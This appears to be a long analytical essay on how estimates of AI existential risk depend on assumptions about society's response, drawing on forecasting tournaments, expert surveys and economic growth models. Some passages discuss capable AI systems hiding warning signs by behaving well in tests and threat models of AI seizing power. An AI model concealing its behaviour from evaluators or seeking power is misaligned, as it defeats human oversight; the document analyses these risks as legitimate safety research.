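People who agree about AI and accept every number in the table can still disagree about the risk "if society does not respond". Their answers can differ sevenfold, depending on how they interpret the phrase. If it means that society happened not to act, the risk is only 5.7%, because inaction probably means that nothing frightening happened. If it means that something kept society from acting whatever it saw, the risk is 13.4%. Someone who takes it to mean that society fails to respond to a real danger will assume that alignment is hard and say 40%.

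In the sentence that Kestin and Soares added to the 2023 survey question, companies proceed "largely unimpeded", but the wording leaves open whether that lack of response is imposed or observed. The companies might be unimpeded because their systems gave nobody a reason to stop them, or because lobbying defeated every attempt. Judging a policy requires the imposed figures, but somebody in 2035 who wants to know how worried to be after a decade without a response needs the observed one.

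Forecasting studies often measure the observed kind. *Conditional Trees* describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tested from May 2022 to October 2023 for finding the questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. A question scores highly if the event it describes is fairly likely and would change the forecast a lot. Based on superforecasters' ratings, "AI causes large-scale deaths, ineffectual response" scored highest, at 6.34% of the maximum possible score, compared with 3.55% for a "warning shot" (an event that reveals the danger without being the catastrophe itself) and 1.68% for a question on revenue from deep learning.

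Those scores are useful for deciding what to watch, but they can't measure how much an effective response would help. The top question combines large-scale deaths, which are evidence that AI is dangerous, with a failure to deal with them. A forecaster who learned that both had happened might sharply raise their estimate of the risk and still believe that no response could have made much difference.

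The same problem affects conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition does not occur. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight imagines a market that puts the chance of rising carbon emissions higher if countries sign a climate treaty than if they don't. The treaty might cause emissions to rise, or rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty. The essay also cites a market from 2022 that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the no-fly zone probably would have raised the risk, but points out that declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might have started a war some other way.

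An election can seem to cause a war in the same way. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. The market then links Clinton's election to an attack that her election does nothing to cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that a conditional probability is what to expect if you observe the condition, and it may give no information about what happens if you bring the condition about.

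Dynomight considers several remedies, most of which fail for AI. Choosing the action at random would break the link with its causes, but no government will decide at random whether to contain AI. Putting the condition well before the outcome rules out reverse causation. In a market on catastrophe by 2050 given a treaty by 2030, for example, the catastrophe can't have caused the treaty. But alignment difficulty remains a hidden common cause of both.

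The remaining option is to ask separate questions for each level of the common cause, as the table does. Dynomight dislikes this method because the questions have to hold fixed everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and nothing that the action affects. The objection has force, since a question that held fixed "whether AI systems later escaped human control", for example, would remove most of what the response was meant to achieve. But this method may be the best one available for an event that nobody can repeat or randomise.

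### Risk that people lowered and risk that was always lower

In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies a related distinction to changes over time. He concludes that the existential risk from climate change has fallen for two reasons. Global emissions are now heading for somewhere between the lower two of four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, which he credits partly to what people did about the danger. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. This second change came from researchers discovering that part of the risk had been smaller all along, not from anyone's efforts to reduce it.

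In the AI model, if researchers prove that alignment is easy, the estimate of catastrophe falls from 8.5% to 1.8%, although nobody has made the world safer. If governments instead bind themselves to respond in every case, and nobody learns anything about how difficult alignment is, the estimate falls only to 6.7%, but the commitment removes some of the danger. A funder who rewarded a ministry according to how far the experts' estimates fell would therefore pay it more after the proof than after the commitment.

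Estimates of catastrophe can also rise while a policy is working. If alarming incidents lead governments to act, a forecaster who hears only that they acted should raise their estimate from 8.5% to 13.0%. Without the policy, a forecaster who knew about the incidents would have had to raise it to 30.5%. The increase to 13.0% is therefore not proof that the policy failed, although critics could cite it as such.

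### How long a response takes

In the table, the response either happens or doesn't. But a response also has to arrive in time, so it matters how soon AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, which is what *timelines* refers to here. The most relevant period is the warning time, between when people can see the danger and when it is too late.

Suppose a response takes six years on average and that the delay follows an exponential distribution. In other words, a response that hasn't yet arrived always has the same chance of arriving within the next year, in this case about 15%. The chance that it arrives within T years is

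1 − e^(−T/6)

This comes to 28% for two years' warning and 81% for ten. If the risk is 20% without the response and 5% with it, the total risk is

two years: (0.28 × 5%) + (0.72 × 20%) ≈ 16%

ten years: (0.81 × 5%) + (0.19 × 20%) ≈ 8%

Two forecasters can agree about alignment and how quickly institutions work, yet one can still put the risk twice as high because she expects less warning. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey accepted that less warning raises the risk.

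Uncertainty about timelines raises the estimate further. A forecaster who thinks two years and ten years of warning are equally likely should average the two risks, which gives 11.8%. Using the average warning of six years instead gives 10.5%, which is too low because four fewer years of warning raise the risk more than four extra years reduce it.

A slowdown can reduce risk even if it only gives people more time to respond. If developers react to the first warning signs by delaying the dangerous systems for two years, a two-year warning becomes a four-year one, the chance of a timely response rises to 49%, and the risk falls from about 16% to about 13%. A single probability for "a response by 2030" leaves out the way a modest early response can make a stronger later one more likely.

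The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the chance of a response stays the same every year. Treaties and laws take a minimum amount of time. If the response always took exactly six years, it would come too late with two years' warning and in time with ten, and the risks would be 20% and 5%. Attention can also fade. Ord concludes from covid that people unite around a common threat for only a few months before old political divisions return. If the 15% yearly chance lasted for only one year after the warning and then dropped to zero, the risk would be 17.7% with either two or ten years' warning.

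### Economists' models of safety effort

Economists link danger with response because people will pay more to avoid a larger risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Avoiding a 2% risk would be worth twice as much. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

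In growth models, society's reaction also depends on its wealth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises two earlier models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and society shifts towards safety as it grows richer. The rising share of spending that goes to health fits this pattern. In Jones's 2016 model, growth competes with safety for inventors but isn't bad in itself. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, by contrast, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, though growing quickly may still be worth it because society becomes rich enough to buy safety sooner.

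Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out how such a society's risk changes over time. Their planner could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but may choose to consume only a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, or *hazard rate*, is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises with technology and falls as society sacrifices consumption for safety. The constant δ̄ sets how dangerous technology is overall. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

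A poor society gives up no consumption to reduce the hazard, because it badly needs that consumption and has less of a future to lose. The hazard therefore rises with technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner eventually starts to sacrifice consumption and the hazard can fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that worsens and then improves as countries develop. Long-run survival is possible in their model only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough (γ > 1 in their notation).

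In their illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a technological catastrophe for good, so the all-things-considered estimate of catastrophe is about 35%. If the planner never made any sacrifice, the hazard would keep growing by 2% a year and catastrophe would be certain, so the no-response estimate is 100% under the same assumptions about technology.

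The formula for the planner's choice also shows how strongly the planner can react to danger. Once sacrifices have begun, x is proportional to δ̄ raised to the power −1/(β + γ − 1), if the value of the future stays fixed. With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, doubling the danger makes the planner cut x by 24%. The hazard then rises by only 15%, since 2 × 0.76² is about 1.15. A forecaster who doubled the risk estimate on learning that technology is twice as dangerous would be ignoring this reaction. Before sacrifices begin, the planner doesn't react, so doubling the danger doubles the hazard unless it is enough to start the sacrifices early.

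These models show how a sensible planner would behave, but no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity would spend heavily to avoid extinction by AI and would in some cases prefer not to build the most powerful systems at all. They describe actual spending on AI safety as massive underinvestment. If they are right, the models greatly overstate how much effort society makes in response to danger. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, calls that model's hazard equation a vast simplification and recommends that readers change their minds only slightly in response to the model's conclusions.

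A dangerous transition to advanced AI might also be over within a decade, and growth of 2% a year would raise possible consumption by only 22% in that time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company whose systems go from automating programming to outdoing the top human experts in 18 months at full speed. A regulator can move computing power into safety research, either from customers or from research on stronger models. If it comes from customers, safety research should get the most computing power relative to customers at the start of the period, although the danger is greatest later. This is because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and the danger ends when the transition does. Safety effort that increases only as danger grows, as in the growth models, would come too late to do the most good.

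Gan's results also show why a response effect may not carry over from one level of danger to another. Early safety research at the customers' expense lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one, giving response effects of 0.68 and 0.56. In both scenarios, the research cuts H, the hazard added up over the whole period, by about half. The response effects differ because the chance of survival is e^(−H), so halving the hazard removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is high. The difference therefore doesn't show that the research works less well when AI is more dangerous. In the two-world table, the response halves the risk at both levels of difficulty, which requires cutting the hazard by slightly more than half at the hard end.

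### When the link weakens or reverses

The 8.5% depends on warning signs appearing mainly where alignment is hard, but capable AI systems may hide these signs by behaving well in tests. Developers may also remove the signs without removing the cause. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies deal with unwanted behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, because nobody can yet analyse in detail what went wrong inside the model.

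Suppose concealment makes warning signs as rare in hard worlds as in easy ones, so that they appear in one out of eight worlds of each kind. The chance of a response is then 20% in both, and the total risk rises from 8.5% to 12.1%. Seeing a response or its absence now gives the same risk as imposing it, 6.7% with a response and 13.4% without, because the response is no longer evidence about difficulty.

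If concealment is perfect, so that hard worlds show no warning signs, the link between difficulty and response reverses. Society responds in 10% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones, and the total risk is 12.7%. Catastrophe follows 4.4% of observed responses and 14.4% of observed failures to respond, which makes responding look more effective than it is. Assuming that response is independent of difficulty now makes the total slightly too low, at 12.3%. The quiet decade that reassured the observer in 2035 now slightly raises the estimated risk.

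Visible events can also be poor evidence of how hard alignment is. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response. Several of these events could happen even if alignment is easy, because a person can do great harm by misusing an obedient system. Society might respond to them whether alignment is easy or hard, or might respond with measures against misuse that do little about systems with unintended aims.

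Society also doesn't reliably respond to warnings. Ord says biosecurity experts expected covid to produce a burst of spending on future pandemics followed by neglect, but that even the burst was disappointingly weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. If society responded to warning signs 40% of the time instead of 90%, the total risk in the AI risk model would be 11.1%.

Racing weakens the link at the same point. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that the growth model treats policy as one decision by the whole world. Even rich countries that understand the danger may build dangerous technology because they fear a rival will conquer them. For AI, the pressure to race may be greatest where the danger is greatest, since the systems that are hardest to control could also be the most useful to whoever has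 them first. If racing cut the chance of a response in hard worlds from 80% to 50%, the total risk would rise to 10.3%. Racing could reverse the link if cheap, popular safeguards spread in easy worlds while rivals in hard worlds refused to slow down.

Society's response can also make things worse, and it is disputed whether slowing AI development would do so. Gan separates *state risk*, which accumulates each month that people live with a dangerous system, from *step risk*, which comes with each advance in capability. Slowing down adds months of state risk without itself changing the step risk of a given advance, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce both. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, because some existing technology would remain risky even if growth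 stopped. That argument concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't rule out slowing AI while safety research continues.

Suppose the response backfires in hard worlds and raises the risk there from 40% to 50%. Society's alertness then does harm, because people respond most often in the worlds where responding increases the risk. The total risk becomes 15.7%, compared with 13.4% if society never responded. Catastrophe would follow 32% of responses and 5.7% of failures to respond. In the original model, where the response halves the risk, the figures were 13.0% and 5.7%. Catastrophe is more common after a response in both cases, so an observer can't tell from that alone whether responding helped.

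## Finding out what a published estimate assumes

To use a published estimate, a reader has to work out what its author assumed about society's reaction. The evidence is usually in the exact question, the definitions, the author's written reasons, and whatever later made the author change the number.

### How to sort an estimate

The exact question is the first thing to check, because a condition in it can show which kind of estimate was given. Phrases such as "without further action" or "largely unimpeded" point to a no-response estimate, and it helps to note whose actions they rule out. "If a treaty takes effect" points to a given-response estimate. A question with no condition, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, calls for an all-things-considered estimate. People don't always answer it that way, though, so classifying their answers requires other evidence.

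The definition of a catastrophe can add an unstated assumption about society's reaction to an estimate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they disagree. The project counted a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A collapse did not count if survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, so a careful forecaster had to consider what people would do after the harm. One participant raised an estimate partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed only in 2120. The same person then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy below $1 trillion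 implied the death of about 85% of humanity. Neither reason involved a new view of AI or society.

If a forecaster's written reasons mention laws, pauses, safeguards or rivalry between companies, the forecaster considered how society would respond, even if only to conclude that the response would fail. Luke Muehlhauser, who has written on AI policy, once described people who were 65–85% confident that superintelligent machines would cause human extinction, and who thought humanity would rise to the challenge in only a small minority of possible worlds. Those are all-things-considered estimates by people with little faith in the response. The estimates may be wrong, but they do take the response into account. When the written reasons don't mention a response, it is harder to tell what the forecaster assumed. A forecaster who writes only about neural networks may have forgotten governments,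 or may have thought them too obvious or too feeble to mention.

When a forecaster revises an estimate, their explanation can show what the original estimate assumed. Suppose a forecaster lowers an estimate from 30% to 20% after a government passes an AI law. The forecaster may have left laws out of the original estimate, or may have included a 40% chance of such a law. The drop alone doesn't show which, because a sound estimate that allowed for the law would also fall once it passed.

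The reader can use this evidence to label the estimate no-response, given-response, all-things-considered or unstated. If the question and the person's reasons conflict, the label should follow the reasons, because they show what the person meant by the number. "Unstated" will often be the right label, and replacing it with another means guessing what the person believed.

### Ord and Shah

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6 from all causes, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He wrote that these all-things-considered estimates allow for "the possibility that we get our act together". He thought the total risk would be about twice as high, or roughly 1 in 3, under business as usual.

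Few authors give both numbers, but Ord does, so we can estimate how likely he thought a serious response was. If a response would remove the risk entirely, he must have given it a 50% chance for the risk to fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. If a response would leave a risk of 1 in 9, he must have given it a 75% chance. By the identity, he therefore thought a serious response was at least as likely as not. That 50% minimum would be lower if his 1 in 3 describes a world kept from responding and he expected people to respond mostly where the danger is greatest.

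The doubling applies to the total, so it doesn't imply that the 1 in 10 for AI would become 1 in 5. Humanity might respond much better or much worse to engineered pandemics than to AI.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises two more difficulties. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. That range is wider than the difference he thought society's response makes. It is also unclear what the 1 in 10 covers. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over power. Anyone comparing his number with an estimate that clearly includes misuse could mistake a difference in scope for a disagreement about how society will react.

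Around the same time, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if *longtermists*, people who give great weight to the far future, did nothing to prevent it. His estimate was about 1 in 20 with the action he expected them to take. He said both numbers were made up, especially the 1 in 20.

Shah's 1 in 10 is a no-response estimate with an unusually mild baseline, since it leaves out only one small group. He expected many other people to weigh in on any decision as important as developing powerful AI, and the result to be fairly cautious. Quoting his 1 in 10 as the risk if nobody added any safeguards would make him sound more optimistic than he was. Shah recalled that Ord preferred unconditional estimates because it is usually unclear exactly what a conditional estimate assumes, as it is with Shah's own baseline.

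Both of Shah's figures are out of date. He became more pessimistic about futures in which AI's abilities jump suddenly, and suggested adding about 5 percentage points to the estimate without longtermists and 4 to the estimate with them, making them roughly 15% and 9%. Longtermist effort halved the risk in the original figures but removes only about a fifth of the added risk, as one would expect if sudden progress leaves people too little time to respond.

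Shah had also considered a surprisingly large effort by longtermists, and guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. This given-response estimate is only slightly below 1 in 20 because he expected diminishing returns from extra effort. He could imagine 1 in 1,000 if the effort were very successful. That last number assumes success, so nobody can use it to decide whether the effort is worth making.

### Arguments that proceed in steps

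The title of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, begins with a condition, and quoting it without that condition turns a warning into an unconditional prediction. Cotra assumed that companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, without pausing, and would take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. This is a no-response argument with a stricter baseline than Kestin and Soares's, because it also rules out restraint by the companies.

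Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the risk up to 2070 into six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

- People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive: 40%.
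- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is just over 5%. Carlsmith circulated this figure in 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

This chain has no separate step for society's response. The 40% chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power accounts for much of it, since people who had just suffered a trillion-dollar disaster would try to prevent another. The estimate is therefore all-things-considered, but nobody can extract a no-response estimate from it, because the 40% also depends on how capable the AI systems are.

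Working through a chain of questions can also change the answer. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a direct estimate of 0.2%, but then worked through Carlsmith's questions and got about a hundredth of that. The sceptic settled on 0.1%, at least twenty times the chain's result.

Society's response is easier to isolate in the model in *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which lists four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier protections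 have failed.

Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. Because the ban is a separate factor, dividing by its chance of failure gives an estimate without it:

| Imagined forecaster | Chance of a ban | Chance of destruction | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27.0% |
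| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

A "cultural plateau" here means a successful ban. Even the forecaster who thinks a ban is the most promising route gives it only a 30% chance, and without that chance the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe would be about 20 percentage points higher.

The last column is a no-ban estimate, which is narrower than a no-response estimate because some of the effort to detect and disable dangerous AI would also be a response. The ban has to protect humanity for thousands of years, so a forecaster could be nearly certain of a ten-year pause and still enter a low number for the ban.

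The division also assumes that the later protections would work equally well in futures where a ban would have happened. That may not hold, because Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents an important route to a ban. If accidents are more common where alignment is hard, the true no-ban estimates would be higher than those in the table.

They note that someone choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy, because the overall probability already includes assumptions about what people will choose. So by their account, the figures in the "chance of destruction" column are all-things-considered estimates.

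### Surveys and the 2022 tournament

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 one, belong under "unstated" because readers can't tell from the question or the median whether respondents were thinking about governments.

A survey designed to explain disagreement about AI risk can still leave out how society will respond. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people in AI and received answers from 111. They rated nine statements, which Field drew from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews. None of the nine is about what governments or developers will do if AI becomes dangerous. The closest is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% agreed with. That statement is about what people are able to do, so someone could agree with it and still doubt that a company would turn off its most profitable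 product.

Field also cites the highest and lowest estimates among well-known researchers: Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Field quotes both without stating what they assume about society's response. If Yampolskiy's figure is all-things-considered, he must think society is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. He could give a useful response a 10% chance, for example, only if he thought humanity would then have at most a 10% chance of surviving. LeCun's figure could mean that AI is harmless whatever people do, or that people will certainly make it safe.

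The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking specialists and superforecasters about dangers up to 2100. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. These medians also come without a stated assumption about how society will react. Superforecasters are used to predicting what will actually happen, which is some reason to read their figures as all-things-considered, but their track record comes mostly from questions that close within two years.

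The table sorts these estimates together with several that circulate in the press.

| Estimate | Figure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 | All-things-considered |
| Ord, all causes, business as usual | About 1 in 3 | No-response |
| Ord, unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | All-things-considered |
| Shah, revised | About 9% | All-things-considered |
| Shah, revised, no longtermist action | About 15% | No-response, mild baseline |
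| Carlsmith, revised | Over 10% | All-things-considered |
| Cotra | "Likely", no number | No-response, strict baseline |
| Williams | 70% in three years | No-response |
| Christiano, fastest and easiest path | About 50% | No-response |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Unstated |
| Irving | About 50% | Unstated |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% | Unstated |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Median 3% for extinction | Unstated |

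Most of the headline figures that people compare come without a stated assumption about how society will react. Sorting them further would require asking the people who gave them. The closest anyone came to that was the follow-up to the 2022 tournament.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, whom the organisers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected this group to put the chance above 10%, and found them mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

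The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, both sides could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

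Nobody in the concerned group raised an estimate, and six lowered theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues published each person's reason:

| Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | An AI takeover might not kill everyone |
| 60% | 30% | Public concern made coordination and a slowdown likelier |
| 25% | 20% | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Other human species' extinctions were a less bleak precedent than expected |
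| 21% | 18% | Regulation had been missing from the model |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Three of the six participants who lowered their estimates cited policy or public reactions. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were starting to pay attention, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about its dangers. The six lowered their estimates by a total of 55 percentage points, and these three account for 38 of them. However, 30 of the 38 came from one person, who called the reaction only part of the reason. If the three had kept their original numbers, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

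Two of the three had already thought about how society would respond. The participant who went from 25% to 20% had "fairly high" expectations of how seriously people would take the risk, and events exceeded them. The one who halved an estimate of 60% had already considered coordination and now thought it more likely. Both may have started with all-things-considered estimates and then received good news. Their revisions are weak evidence of sleepwalk bias, since people who forecast without bias also get good news about half the time.

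The participant who went from 21% to 18% wrote of regulation, "I did not really include this as part of my original model", and now thought it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The question had no condition, so it called for an estimate that took everything into account, but the 21% was in effect a no-response estimate. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the revised figure implies a risk of 16% with regulation, since (0.6 × 16%) + (0.4 × 21%) = 18%.

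So at least one well-informed person, answering a carefully defined question, left regulation out, and including it lowered the estimate by a seventh. The study can't show how common such omissions are or how large the correction would usually be. Nobody asked the other participants whether their original estimates included society's response. Five concerned participants never changed their estimates, and they may have included the response from the start or never included it. The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the eleven concerned participants aren't a representative sample of AI experts. The one clear omission came to light only because the news that spring happened to be about policy.

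Some sceptics also changed their estimates because of how they thought society might react to AI. One went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which became the sceptics' new median, partly because AI might prove so useful that people would be less likely to regulate it or keep it out of places where it could do harm. Another came down to 2%, partly because rules restricting open-source work looked increasingly likely and might slow the technology.

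### Disagreement about whether the response will be adequate

The organisers found four main disagreements, one of which was whether society will respond adequately. The others were how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, and how hard killing everyone would be.

Sceptics expected people to pay attention and install safeguards, and thought governments usually regulate effectively. One compared humanity to an immune system, arguing that if AI does something bad by 2030, people will act, so the event need not raise the long-term risk. Concerned participants answered that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change have not been good enough, that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that companies gain from taking risks that expose everyone to harm.

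A sceptic with the alias James described a version of the self-defeating prediction. He said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people work on the problem. He added that the researchers' forecasts might be high partly because people like him were unworried. He found it odd, and perhaps unwise, to be more confident than the researchers that they would make progress.

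Sceptics thought specific AI policies less likely than concerned participants did, which doesn't fit the idea that they give low estimates because they trust governments. The median sceptic gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, compared with 80% for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also gave lower chances to an enforced international pause of at least six months (3% against 5%) and to an international AI safety body that included the US and China (15% against 25%). They may have expected AI to be too harmless by 2030 to provoke such measures.

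The pattern reverses over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people will have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or some other reason. The median in the concerned group was 4%. Sceptics may therefore expect more restraint eventually, although their estimate also covers cases where cost rather than caution limits deployment.

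Some of these response probabilities were also unstable. In a forecast meant to take ten minutes, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four of twelve US policy ideas published by Muehlhauser would be in force by 2030. In an hour-long forecast, the median sceptic gave a 50% chance to at least five of the twelve by the end of 2030. The median concerned forecaster's probability fell from 65% to 36%. The sceptics' numbers are hard to reconcile because five policies are harder to get than four, although the deadlines may differ by a year.

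A low estimate didn't always rest on confidence in safeguards either. Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, said in a call that existing safeguards did not seem sufficient and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. He guessed that the effort would be haphazard and partly effective. His opponent, Wesley, could not see how these views led to an estimate of 1 in 1,000. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of his probability for the many outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Raising Blake's estimate to correct for too much faith in society would therefore miss the main reason it was low.

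The participants also gave estimates that assumed particular policies. In the concerned group, the median risk was 18% if the US adopted at least five of the twelve ideas and 28% if it did not. It was 9% with an enforced pause of six months or more and 22% without one. The median was 21% with or without a testing requirement. The organisers asked only for the risk with each policy. They calculated the risk without it from each person's overall estimate and the probability that person gave to the policy being adopted.

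Dividing 18% by 28% gives 0.65, but this ratio is not a response effect. The organisers noticed that participants could read the question as asking what the policy would cause or what its adoption would reveal about the world in 2030, and concluded from the written reasons that most had read it the second way. All eleven concerned participants said they would be less worried if the policies passed, so for them the good news outweighed any sign that AI had become alarming.

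The same forecasts can be used to calculate how much the two sides expect their disagreement to shrink once they know whether the US has adopted the policies by 2030. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would shrink by about 0.05%. The two sides disagree about whether society's response will be adequate, but learning whether the US adopted this one package of policies would do almost nothing to settle that.

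## What experts say when the response is stated

The 2023 collaboration asked people only for the risk with each policy. A more direct method is to ask the same people for the risk in a future with a response and in one without. Dividing the risk with the response by the risk without it gives the response's effect, as long as people treat the response as imposed or withheld. This ratio is useful even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who answers 20% with the response and 40% without it, and someone who answers 0.2% and 0.4%, both think the response would halve the risk.

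### Two scenarios for 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used this method in a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

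For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is far below extinction. If an expert added up losses over the five years, just over $20 billion a year would reach it.

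The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 risks under two scenarios. The first was business as usual, with no new AI-specific measures. The second was "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

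| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 0.53 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

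By these figures, pragmatic efforts would remove roughly half of each risk in the table. The serious effort Anna and Boris had in mind was a much stronger response, cutting the risk from 30% to 5%, a ratio of 0.17.

Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall. Comparing ratios partly corrects for this, because a response that halves every risk takes 10 points off a 20% risk and 5 points off a 10% risk, which is the same proportion. Higher starting figures also can't explain why competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points while power centralisation, which started higher, fell by only 7.

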